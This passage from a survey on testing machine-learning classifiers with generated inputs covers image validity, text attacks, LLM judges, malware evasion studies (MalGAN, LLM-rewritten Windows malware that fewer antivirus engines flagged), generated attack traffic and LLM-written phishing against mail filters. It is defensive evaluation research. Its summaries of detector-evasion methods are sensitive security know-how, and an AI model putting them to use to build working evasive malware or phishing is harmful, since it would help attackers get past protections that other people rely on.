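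The drop at the validity stage depends partly on the counting rule. An image counted as valid only if both assessors judged it valid, and the 73 house numbers excluded at that stage include some on which they disagreed. A different rule would change the number, but probably no reasonable rule would bring 4 close to 95.

### Automated validators

Having two people look at every image is slow, so researchers have built programs to filter out the invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the classifier's training images. A VAE reconstructs familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so both programs reject an image if its reconstruction error is too high, though they set different thresholds.

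*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced DAIV. DAIV needs a second set of images that are certainly invalid, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier. It scores both sets by the probability the VAE assigns to each image, tries a range of thresholds, and keeps the one with the highest F-measure. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if few digits and few clothes fall on the wrong side of the threshold. It was 0.99 for digits against clothes, but distorted digits are much harder to judge valid or invalid than pictures of clothes.

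SelfOracle needs no invalid images. It measures the VAE's rebuilding error on the training images and fits a Gamma distribution, with density g, to those errors. The tester chooses the share α of ordinary images that the validator may wrongly reject, and the threshold θ follows from

$$\int_{\theta}^{\infty} g(u)\,du = \alpha$$

Riccio and Tonella set α to 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000.

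On average, the two validators accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. A program that accepted every image would have matched people nearly 90% of the time, because most of the images were valid. Across the three tasks, people agreed that 95 images were invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of these, along with 216 images that people considered valid, and SelfOracle rejected 29, along with 107 that people considered valid. Most of the correct rejections were of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, but both validators rejected almost all of those images, including 46 that people could read.

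On ImageNet, neither validator rejected anything. The VAE had learned so many textures and shapes from the varied photographs that it could reconstruct almost any image, including some Sinvad images that people saw as meaningless patchwork.

Neither score depends on the expected class, so a better VAE would not solve the problem of changed labels. If a 5 has turned into a clear 1, the VAE rebuilds it as well as any other 1 and the validator accepts it. Maryam and colleagues gave this as a reason for using people instead.

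Newer validators learn from human judgements. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of image similarity with active learning, in which the program selects a limited number of images for a person to label. The resulting validator was on average at least 12.9% more accurate than the methods it was compared with. *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) also aligns a validator with human judgement, but that validator predicts whether an input is valid and does not check its label.

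### Invalid inputs and coverage

Some testers judge a test set by its *coverage* as well as by the failures it finds. In ordinary software, coverage is the share of the code that the tests run. The equivalent for a neural network, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold on at least one test. Invalid inputs to ordinary software mostly run the error-handling code, so testers can tell what those inputs covered, but in a neural network they pass through the same neurons as valid inputs, so testers can't separate their coverage this way.

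Dola and colleagues ran three test generators on eight digit and house-number classifiers and used VAEs to separate valid tests from invalid ones. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid. In one small network with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons (69% coverage), and adding 100 invalid tests raised the total to 42 (81%).

The invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons, taken over all combinations of network, generator and four coverage measures. A third of these comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which generated only invalid tests, so their coverage could not be lower than that of valid ones. Without DeepConcolic the share is just under 60%, which still makes high coverage a doubtful sign of a good test set.

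But "invalid" here means a VAE classified the image as unlike the training data. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with another generative model, PixelCNN++, it rejected every digit from DLFuzz, whereas the VAE rejected fewer than half. Riccio and Tonella's assessors accepted every DLFuzz digit they agreed on. So the 42% probably includes many images that people could read, and the safer conclusion is that unfamiliar inputs raise coverage, whether or not they are valid.

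### Text that changes its meaning

In text, changing one word can reverse the correct label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks that replace words until a classifier makes a mistake. The texts were film and service reviews of at most 50 words, which the classifiers sorted into positive and negative. Participants labelled altered and unaltered reviews without knowing which was which.

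People gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered reviews. They therefore disagreed with the dataset's labels on about one review in nine before any attack, and the attacks added about 17 percentage points to that disagreement. The results varied widely by attack. For BAE and CLARE, people chose the original label 55.4% of the time, hardly better than chance. For four other attacks, they chose it 84–88% of the time, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference from unaltered text.

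Limiting the number of changed words would not have helped, because that number had no measurable effect on whether people kept the label. This casts doubt on the assumption that small changes are safe. Automatic checks also did poorly. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported new errors in 40.6%.

The survey also asked whether a computer had altered the text. Respondents suspected alteration in 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. One attack kept the label 86.8% of the time but aroused suspicion 63.9% of the time.

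### Language and vision models as judges

Running a large model on all of a company's mail may cost too much, but using it to check a few thousand test results may not. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses a large model to check failures of models that answer questions about images. The tool alters the image, the text or both. It first filters the rewritten texts, keeping one only if a language model estimates a probability of at least 0.8 that the original implies the rewrite and at least 0.8 that the rewrite implies the original.

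When the model under test gives an unexpected answer, a separate vision-language model judges the case in two steps:

1. It receives the seed, the seed's correct answer and the altered input, and decides whether that answer still holds. It doesn't see what the model under test answered, so that answer cannot influence it.
2. In a new call it also receives the answer from the model under test, and decides whether that answer is wrong.

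Of 148,314 unexpected answers, the judge confirmed 81.7% as failures. In 14.8% the correct answer had changed, and in 2.1% the input was invalid or the judge abstained. The other 1.4% were correct answers that the dataset didn't list, such as synonyms. Altered text caused more problems than altered images, especially for statements about a picture, where a rewrite may change a word such as "two" or "all". Graduate students labelled a sample of the confirmed failures and agreed with the judge on 88.8–94.6% of them, depending on the task and type of input. People would therefore probably confirm about three quarters of the original unexpected answers as failures, even after the filters had removed the most doubtful inputs.

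How well such judges do elsewhere depends on the question. In *EquiSteer* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 600 generated images of people and matched human annotators at least 97.8% of the time on gender and on whether the person wore glasses. On race, with five options, it matched one annotator about 95% of the time and the other 83–86%, but the two annotators matched each other only 79–80% of the time. When people disagree that often, a high score for the judge is weak evidence that it is right, because many of the images have no settled label that would show a classifier was wrong.

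How a judge model is asked also affects its accuracy. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses an automatic judging procedure that agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that require locating evidence in the image, a model that was simply asked the question matched the human answer only 68.4% of the time. Within the full procedure, three different judge models agreed with one another on about 97% of the questions, slightly more often than the procedure agreed with people. Checking one judge model against another may therefore miss mistakes they share.

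A judge also has to be independent of the classifier under test. If the same language model acts as the phishing filter and as the judge, it will tend to mark its own errors as correct. Duan, Lin and Yang chose a judge from a family that included none of the models they tested.

### Who could judge an email?

All of these agreement rates come from pictures, so a tester working with emails would have to measure the judge's agreement with people again. A crowd worker can tell whether a review is positive by reading it, but whether an email is phishing may depend on who sent it and where its links go. The assessor should therefore probably be a security analyst who can see both.

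The analyst mainly needs to decide whether the rewrite still attempts the attack. If the original email sent readers to a false login page, the rewrite must keep the link and the reason to click it. Software can check the link, and a language model could check the rest, with the analyst reviewing a sample. A filter that passes a phishing email has made a mistake even if the email is clumsy. Dyrmishi and colleagues would add that the email must convince its reader, since it still has to fool somebody after it gets past the filter, and this does affect how much harm the failure could do.

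The analyst has to check the emails that the filter blocked as well as those it passed. In the earlier example, a filter passed 200 of 500 rewritten attacks. If 50 of those 200 are no longer attacks, and neither are 10 of the 300 that the filter blocked, then the filter missed 150 of 440 real attacks, and its miss rate is 34% instead of 40%. Removing only the 50 would give 150 out of 450, or 33%. The difference is small here because the filter blocked few harmless rewrites, but it grows as the filter blocks more of them. Blocked harmless rewrites are false alarms, and a tester who assumes that every rewrite is an attack will count them as successes.

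## Does a generated attack have to work as an attack?

A rewritten phishing email keeps its label as long as it still attempts the attack, which an analyst can usually judge by reading it. Programs are harder to judge. A generated program that crashes when it starts harms nobody, so a malware detector that lets it through has arguably made no mistake. The same goes for packets that no server would accept and card payments that the bank's own software would reject before any classifier scored them.

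Generators that work in feature space produce feature values without building an object that has them, so the classifier may misclassify a set of values that no real object has.

### From features back to programs

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes feature extraction as a function φ that maps a program z to a feature vector x = φ(z). Going back from x to a program is difficult because several programs can share the same features and many vectors don't correspond to any program. Images mostly don't have this problem, since an attacker can set each pixel independently and any grid of allowed pixel values is an image.

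Bao, Trousil and colleagues (2025) ran into both difficulties in *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI*. To get more training examples for rare malware families, they listed the processor instructions in each program, represented each kind of instruction by 104 numbers, and averaged those numbers over the file. They then trained two GANs and a diffusion model to generate new averages. An average discards the order of the instructions, so a working program and a scrambled copy of it have the same average. A generated average may also not match any possible mix of instructions.

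Bao and colleagues call their generated vectors synthetic malware samples, but none of them can run. This hardly affects their purpose, which was to train classifiers that take the same kind of average as input. It would be a serious problem for anyone who used the vectors to argue that a detector misses new malware.

### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out what a changed object has to satisfy before it counts as a real attack:

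- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code to a program but not removing any.
- Preserved semantics: the object must still do what it did before. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so Pierazzi and colleagues define it through a chosen set of tests, on all of which the two versions must behave alike.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects the object must find it believable. This usually takes human judgement.
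- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any automatic processing that comes before the classifier, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Some earlier attacks on Android malware detectors look weak by this standard. One only added entries to the manifest, the file where an app declares its components and permissions. A simple check for unused permissions could remove these entries. Another attack may have changed what the apps did, which might explain why so many of the modified apps failed.

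Meeting the constraints also changes features that the attacker never meant to touch. If the attacker wants to change the features by δ, the finished program has the features

$$x + \delta + \eta$$

where η contains the *side-effect features*. Suppose a detector adds up one weight for each feature an app has and flags any app with a total above 0. A malicious app scores 2.0. In feature space, the attacker switches on two features with weights of −1.5 and −1.0, so the total falls to −0.5 and the vector passes. In a working app, the code that produces those two features also needs a permission with a weight of +0.8. The total is now 0.3, and the detector flags the app.

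Side effects can also help the attacker if their weights are negative. For software, the attacker generally can't calculate the side effects (η) in advance, and so has to build the app and score it.

Working attacks can still be produced in large numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues built an Android attack that uses program analysis, with no generative model, to add working code from harmless apps to malicious ones. They tried it on DREBIN, a detector that adds up weights as just described, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weight over more features. Using a collection of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded both detectors and produced thousands of modified apps, taking a few minutes per app on average. However, their attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights.

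### MalGAN, an attack on feature vectors

MalGAN, which Hu and Tan (2017) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, is an early example of a generator that works only in feature space. They collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and described each by 160 yes-or-no features. Each feature records whether the program calls one particular system function. Training repeats these steps:

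1. The generator takes a malware vector m and ten random numbers, and outputs 160 numbers between 0 and 1. Rounding them gives a vector o′ of zeros and ones.
2. The attack vector is m′ = m OR o′, so it has every feature of the original and usually some more.
3. The detector under attack labels a batch of these vectors, together with a batch of harmless programs.
4. A second neural network, the substitute detector, learns to copy those labels.
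5. The generator adjusts its weights to lower the substitute's malware score.

A substitute detector supplies the gradients that an outsider can't get from the real one. Hu and Tan let the generator add features but never remove them, because removing one, such as the call to write a file, may break the program.

On programs held out for testing, a random forest (a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees) detected 95.4% of the original malware but only 0.2% of the altered vectors. Detection fell to zero for four of the other five detectors. When MalGAN and the detector were trained on separate data, no detector caught more than 2.1%. The forest still detected 91% of the output of an older gradient-based method. Hu and Tan then retrained the forest on MalGAN's vectors, and it caught all of them. After they retrained MalGAN, detection fell to zero. They repeated this exchange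 ten times with the same result.

Hu and Tan tested only feature vectors and never built or ran an altered program. The add-only rule limits the available transformations, but it is the only reason to think the malware would still work. The training loss doesn't penalise the number of added calls, so an altered program could look very strange to an analyst. If the extra calls never run, preprocessing might strip them out. An outsider can submit programs to a commercial detector but not feature vectors, so step 3 of the training procedure would need a finished program for every vector in every batch.

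The weakness is probably real. A detector that treats some features as signs of harmlessness is open to an attacker who adds them to malware, and Pierazzi and colleagues later exploited the same weakness with complete apps. But MalGAN's 0.2% is not an estimate of how much working malware such a detector would catch.

### Malware rewritten by a language model

A language model can work directly in the problem space by rewriting source code, which is then compiled into a program. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used an openly available model to produce 618 variants of ten pieces of Windows malware. The model's code often failed to compile, so one researcher spent a total of 13.7 hours correcting it by hand, or a little over a minute per variant on average.

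They submitted the variants to VirusTotal and measured what share of its antivirus engines flagged each one. The share was lower than for the original in 449 of the 618 cases. Typical drops were 10 to 15 percentage points, with a drop of 31 points for one simple program. The averages for six of the ten programs were:

| Malware | Engines that flagged the original | Engines that flagged the variants, on average | Variants with lower detection that kept their function |
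|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Fungus | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Conti | 65% | 64% | 20% |

To check whether a variant still worked, the researchers ran it and the original in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing malware. They recorded the system functions that each program called, in order, and found the longest series of calls that appears in both recordings in the same order. The score is

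$$\frac{\text{length of the longest shared series}}{\text{number of calls by the original}}$$

If the original makes 200 calls and the variant makes 194 of them in the same order, the score is 0.97. Extra calls in between don't lower the score. The researchers required at least 0.96, a threshold they chose after comparing detailed sandbox reports for a selection of variants.

Checking a variant's calls in a sandbox is reasonable but incomplete. Malware that waits for a date or a command may never run its harmful code there. A variant can also make the right calls with the wrong data, for example by encrypting files with a broken key. The check may therefore pass some variants that don't work and reject a few that work in a different way.

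Even with this check, four out of five Conti variants with lower detection no longer behaved like the original. The average detection rates include these broken variants, so they don't measure how often engines detect working malware. Most engines also still flagged most of the variants, and a company can't tell from an average over all engines whether its own product missed them.

The abstract of *LLMalMorph* also gives a success rate of up to 91% against a detector based on machine learning. The researchers started with three such detectors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Two of them missed all ten original programs, so there was no detection to evade. The third, Malgraph, flagged four, and the researchers tested variants of those four made with six rewriting strategies. The 91% is the highest rate among the 24 combinations of program and strategy, and in 15 of them no variant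 evaded detection. It comes from variants of one program, Babuk, and the exact figure is 90.909%, so it is probably 10 successes out of 11. Those variants build on one another, so they are far from 11 independent tests.

The 91% includes every variant that Malgraph passed, whether or not the variant worked. Of the Babuk variants that fewer VirusTotal engines detected, only 30% still worked. The study does show that a general-purpose model, with a little human help, can produce some working variants that fewer engines detect. It doesn't show how often attackers do this.

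### Attack traffic written by language models

Web attacks travel as text, so a language model can write them too. In *Improving Generalization on Cybersecurity Tasks with Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning*, Huang, Valentim and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max write 11,000 web requests with server replies, 1,000 for each of 11 types of attack. They trained four classifiers only on real attacks, which the network company Huawei had recorded at its customers. They then tested how well each classifier could identify the type of attack, out of 15 options, in later real attacks and in the generated ones.

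| Classifier | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, generated | Macro F1, real | Macro F1, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALM, the new method | 68.1% | 24.4% | 30.1% | 14.3% |
| Word counts with a random forest | 65.7% | 16.0% | 29.8% | 9.0% |
| Fine-tuned language model for code | 62.3% | 20.6% | 26.0% | 13.2% |
| Most similar known attacks | 48.9% | 8.1% | 20.9% | 4.3% |

The lower scores on generated attacks may not mean that the classifiers fail on new attacks, because several other things changed between the two tests. The real attacks are mostly of a few common types, on which all four classifiers do fairly well. The most common type in the real collection, code execution, is missing from the generated set. Macro F1 partly corrects for this difference in the mix of types, because it is the unweighted average of the F-measures for each type. SALM's macro F1 falls by about half, while its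 accuracy falls by nearly two thirds.

The labels on the generated requests may also differ from the ones Huawei's analysts would have chosen. Huawei's categories overlap (one is for injection attacks and another for code execution, which an injection can cause), and the language models had no information about the company's conventions. A classifier might therefore choose the analysts' label and still be marked wrong. Huang and colleagues add that the generated traffic contains patterns that don't occur in real traffic.

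They don't describe any check that the attacks work. The language models wrote the server's replies as well as the requests, so a reply that shows a successful attack isn't evidence that the attack would work on a real server. Because every input in the set is an attack, the test measures how well a classifier sorts attacks into types, not how often it misses them. A classifier that mistakes one type of attack for another has still detected an attack.

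The set seems more useful for comparing classifiers. SALM ranks first and the search for similar attacks ranks last on both kinds of traffic, and only the middle two methods swap places. But the search scores 8.1% on generated traffic, about what random guessing would give, which leaves little room to tell weak methods apart.

### Are generated network flows realistic enough?

Most intrusion detectors that use machine learning read statistics about a whole connection, or *flow*, such as its duration, the number of packets and their average size. In *Synthetic Network Packet Generation through Statistical Learning and Genetic Algorithms*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) generate records of 75 such statistics, which they call packets. One of their two generators samples at random around the patterns in the real data, and the other improves a population of candidates over many rounds.

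Both generators force every value into the range seen in real records of the same class. Two anomaly detectors, programs that learn what ordinary records look like, must then accept the result. Newly trained detectors check the finished set, which passes if they reject less than 30% of it. Both generators passed for all 12 classes of traffic. The highest rejection rate for any class was 13.2% for the random sampler and 2.5% for the other generator.

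One attack class, ARP spoofing, had only five real records, from which each generator produced 1,000. These sets also passed, but they were almost certain to, because every generated value lies between the lowest and highest of five real values, and any checker for that class has only the same five records to learn from. The 1,000 records therefore add almost no information about how ARP spoofing varies.

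Keeping each value in range doesn't guarantee that a record is possible either. Suppose the smallest packet in a flow ranges from 40 to 100 bytes in the real data, and the average packet from 60 to 500. A generated flow with a smallest packet of 90 bytes and an average of 70 is within both ranges, but it can't exist because the average can't be below the minimum. The anomaly detectors may catch a case like this, but no rule ensures that they will. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee valid protocol states and that it treats each record separately, without the order of events in real traffic. They also haven't tested how the records affect an intrusion detector, so we don't know whether the records are realistic enough for that purpose.

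### Noise around a class average

The same team's *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares three intrusion detectors on traffic from smart devices. One part of it, under the name "diffusion-based reconstruction", is meant to show whether a detector has learned general patterns or only memorised its training examples. There is no diffusion model in it. For each class c, Raj and colleagues compute the average record μ_c and draw 200 samples from

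$$x_{\text{syn}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_c,\; 0.1^2 I)$$

They add a small independent random amount to each of the average's 30 features. Each feature is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 over all the training traffic, so the noise is about a tenth of the ordinary variation.

Samples made this way are on average about 0.8 apart. Raj and colleagues found that real records of the same class were on average more than 8 apart for password-guessing attacks, so the generated records for that class are about ten times closer together than the real ones. They sit around the middle of the class, where a classifier is least likely to go wrong unless the class has an odd shape. A new attack would more likely lie at the edge of a known class or outside all of them, where this method produces no samples. The paper gives no accuracy for these samples, but even 100% would show little more than that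 the detector recognises a typical case.

The average may not be a possible flow. If half the attacks in a class use port 80 and half use port 8080, the average is port 4080, which none of them use. The noise also ignores relations between features, such as the one between minimum and average packet size.

The paper's main results come from pixel-style attacks that nudge every feature in the direction of the gradient. At the smallest step, a neural network kept 95.5% accuracy while a random forest fell from 99.98% to 26.8%. The forest has no gradients, so Raj and colleagues reused the attacks they had made against the network. Because of these results, they recommend the neural network for live use. But the nudged features include port numbers and a protocol code that must be a whole number, so a value such as 1.02 is impossible in a real packet. Raj and colleagues write that all of these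 attacks produce broken packets. The forest's sharp decision thresholds may well be a weakness, but showing whether an attacker can exploit it would require altered traffic that still works.

### Records that obey the rules

For tables of data, such as bank records, a tester can at least write down many of the rules that a realistic record must follow. Dyrmishi's blog post *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* gives the example of a flagged card transaction of 500 by a 35-year-old with an income of 4,000. Changing the amount to 999,999,999 might get it past a fraud classifier, but the bank's other checks would stop it. Dyrmishi distinguishes rules about which fields can change (a date of birth can't), rules about the values a field may take, and rules that connect several fields.

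Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data*, developed a *constraint layer* that enforces such rules on a generator's output. Each rule is a linear inequality over the fields x_k of a record:

$$\sum_k w_k x_k + b \ge 0$$

The layer checks every generated record and makes a minimal change to any that break a rule, so that they comply. Suppose a classifier flags a card account with an average payment of 180 and a largest payment of 500. To get the record past the classifier, a generator raises the average to 520 and leaves the largest payment alone. The largest payment minus the average is now −20, which breaks the rule that it must be at least 0. The layer either raises the largest payment to 520 or lowers the average to 500, depending on the order of repairs the tester has set. The classifier then has to score the record again, because it may flag the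 repaired version.

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, measured what the layer adds. They adapted three GANs and a VAE to start from a real record and alter it, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{generator}} - \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \beta L_{\text{pert}}$$

L_generator is the model's usual loss and keeps the records realistic. L_adv is the classifier's loss on the altered record, and the generator is trained to raise it. L_pert is the size of the change. An attack succeeds only if the change is small, the prediction is wrong and the record obeys every rule. The table gives the success rates of the best generator, a WGAN (a type of GAN), against one of three classifiers. "Older attacks" gives the best result from three other methods, two gradient-based and one genetic search, which also follow the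 rules.

| Dataset | Errors on unaltered records | No layer | Layer added after training | Layer also used in training | Older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 4% | 73% | 73% | 52% | 94% |
| WiDS | 19% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 45% |
| Heloc | 28% | 31% | 93% | 46% | 99% |
| FSP | 24% | 30% | 70% | 73% | 92% |

On Heloc, a set of credit records, the layer raised the success rate from 31% to 93%. The rate rose because records that break a rule count as failures, and the layer turns many of them into valid ones. A tester who ignored the rules would have counted those invalid records as successes. On URL, adding the layer after training made no difference, probably because few of the misleading records broke a rule. On WiDS, every version did worse than leaving the records alone.

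Adding the layer after training helped in 38 of 48 cases across all generators, datasets and classifiers. Only WGAN clearly raised the classifiers' error rates, and the genetic search beat it in all 12 comparisons. The generator is faster, though, because once trained it needs no new search for each record, and the layer adds at most about a tenth of a second to a batch. None of the four datasets contains payment fraud, so the figures for a bank's fraud classifier could be quite different.

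A record can also obey the rules and still be impossible. Simonetto, whose doctoral thesis applies similar attacks to a real system at a bank, calls obeying them a necessary condition for an example to occur in reality. A fraudster can choose the amount of the next payment but can't rewrite the account's history, and a rule about averages doesn't capture that limit. Altering a record may also change its correct label. *The Forgotten Domain*, another post by Dyrmishi, mentions a switch from "employed" to "unemployed", which is a valid entry but may change the right decision about the applicant.

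Generated bank records can also serve as shared test data that doesn't target any particular classifier. *Turning the Tables* (2022) presents the Bank Account Fraud suite, a GAN-based collection from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Large public tables from real, high-stakes decisions are scarce, and the older ones often lack features of live data such as rare positive cases and changes over time. The suite includes both, and is also meant for testing whether a classifier treats groups of people fairly. It is useful for comparing classifiers under the same drift or imbalance. Like other generated data, it is less suited to finding new attacks, and no fraudster had to carry out the frauds it contains.

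### When feature-space tests are still useful

Building working attacks is slow, and testing in feature space first can save much of that work. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack on an object can exist only if an attack on its feature vector exists under the corresponding constraints. A tester who can rule out the feature-space attack therefore doesn't need to try building the real one.

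For a simple detector, one sum can show whether evasion is possible. The detector in the earlier example flags any app with a total above 0. Suppose an attacker can only add features to a malicious app that scores 2.0. If the weights of all the negative-weight features the app lacks add up to −1.6, adding every one of them lowers the score only to 0.4, and the detector still flags the app. Side effects can't help the attacker, because they also only add features, and the sum already includes every feature that could lower the score.

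For more complicated detectors, the tester needs a proof that covers every allowed change, not just a failed search. The constraints must also allow everything a real attacker could do. If the tester forbids removals and an attacker finds a way to remove something without breaking the attack, the proof does not cover that attack.

A successful feature-space attack still gives the tester a starting point. Given thousands of misclassified vectors, the tester can see which features recur and try to build working attacks around them. If every attempt fails, the weakness may not be exploitable, at least with the methods the tester tried.

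*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested text classifiers, botnet detectors and malware detectors. It found that hardening them with unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protected against realistic attacks only under specific conditions. An earlier study, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), found that hardening in feature space could leave a detector open to real attacks. Much of the problem went away when the researchers identified the features that malware can't change without breaking and held them fixed in the simulated attacks.

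A tester can apply the same idea to the search by varying only the features that an attacker can set directly. Pierazzi and colleagues show that this is sound as long as the attacker has a working way to make each change. An applicant for a bank account types in many of the values on the form, so a test that changes only those values, within the form's limits, comes close to what a fraudster could submit. Values that the bank calculates or looks up must change only as a result of something the applicant could do.

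## What do machine-written phishing emails reveal about mail filters?

A phishing email doesn't have to compile or run, so a language model can write one in seconds and a tester can put it straight through a filter. In the survey *SoK* (2025, revised August 2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues used collections of such emails to test ten phishing detectors as released, without retraining. Five come from academic papers: XGBoost (decision trees that classify emails by writing style), T5-Phishing, PiMRef, ScamLLM and SecureNet. The other five, which the researchers call industrial, are Phishing Email Agent, Rspamd, SpamScanner, SpamAssassin and PhishingV3. None of them is the filter of a large mail provider.

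### The Matthews correlation coefficient

They scored the detectors mainly by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines misses and false alarms in one number:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP is the number of phishing emails caught, FN the number missed, FP the number of legitimate emails flagged and TN the number passed. A perfect filter scores 1, a filter that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. A filter that flags every email scores 0, even though its catch rate is 100%.

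But very different filters can have nearly the same MCC. On a test set of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, a filter that catches only 74 of the phishing emails and raises no false alarms scores 0.196. A filter that catches 878 but also flags 720 legitimate emails scores 0.197.

A filter's Matthews correlation coefficient depends on how much of the test set is phishing. A filter that misses 10% of phishing emails and flags 5% of legitimate ones scores 0.85 when half the emails are phishing and 0.36 when 1% are.

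### Human-written and machine-written mail

Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on the machine-written collections than on the human-written ones. The scores for eight of them were:

| Detector | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SpamScanner | 0.14 | 0.10 |
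| PiMRef | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| T5-Phishing | 0.08 | −0.04 |

Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written mail, but the size of the drop varied. PiMRef's score fell only from 0.083 to 0.076, and several others were already close to guessing on human-written mail. The large drops were among the detectors that had worked well on human-written mail.

Even those drops don't show that machine authorship is the cause, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The two groups of emails come from different collections, which can differ in subject, age, format and labelling errors as well as authorship. If the share of phishing emails also differs, that alone can change the MCC.

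The legitimate emails also changed. Chen and colleagues used a separate model to score each email for pairs of persuasion principles, such as authority combined with scarcity. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every pair they reported. In machine-written mail, phishing scored higher on only two pairs, and only slightly. Machine-written phishing was more persuasive than human-written phishing, but legitimate mail had usually gained more. For the pair that combines liking with itself, the median score rose by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in legitimate mail. A detector could therefore score worse because it flags polished legitimate emails, even if it misses no more attacks than before.

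In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM, a small neural network that reads an email word by word, on real emails and tested it on emails generated by OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Its accuracy fell from 87.0% on real emails to 80.7% on generated ones, but the share of phishing it caught rose from 84.4% to 96.5%. The published figures imply that its false-alarm rate rose from roughly 11% to 33%. Someone who saw only the accuracy would probably have concluded that machine-written phishing gets past the filter.

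To isolate the effect of authorship, a tester needs human and machine versions of the same message. The rewrites by Toth and colleagues come close to this, and only one of the two models tested on them, Qwen, did worse than on the real emails. The rewrites differ from their seed emails in length and lack the stray formatting of old emails, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate authorship. Still, it doesn't support the idea that machine wording is harder for every filter.

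### The same messages, rewritten differently

Chen and colleagues also ran two much more tightly controlled comparisons. In one, they rewrote each of 1,600 phishing messages using three procedures. One mainly swaps words for synonyms, another follows a fixed list of rules, and the third lets the model rewrite freely as long as names and other entities stay consistent.

The choice of procedure changed which emails the detectors caught. SecureNet scored 0.74 on the synonym swaps and 0.46 on the free rewrites. ScamLLM fell from 0.57 to 0.01, which is no better than guessing, while SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42. Six detectors did worse on the free rewrites and four did better, so which procedure is harder depends on the filter. A tester who used only one procedure would have ranked ScamLLM either far ahead of SpamAssassin or far behind it, depending on the procedure.

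### The same prompts, different generators

For the other comparison, Chen and colleagues kept the prompts and the procedure fixed and changed only the language model that wrote the emails. These are the MCC scores for five of the detectors:

| Detector | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
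| ScamLLM | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Rspamd | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Of the ten detectors, SecureNet performs best on emails from Llama and Ministral, PhishingV3 on emails from Claude, and ScamLLM on the rest. PhishingV3 performs consistently across five generators but is nearly useless on emails from DeepSeek. Rspamd's three scores are zero to four decimal places, probably because it classified every email in those sets the same way.

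SecureNet caught 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing emails and XGBoost caught 87.8%, yet their MCCs were almost the same, at 0.196 and 0.197. If half the emails in that test were legitimate, then, as in the earlier example, SecureNet raised almost no false alarms and XGBoost flagged about 72% of legitimate mail. A different mix would change the 72%, but XGBoost must still have raised a great many false alarms.

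The generators wrote noticeably different emails from the same prompts. An instruction to visit a particular link or page appeared in 37% of GPT-5.4's emails and 84% of Gemini's. The share of emails with a request to click or open something ranged from 23% to 60%, depending on the generator.

### What the missed emails lacked

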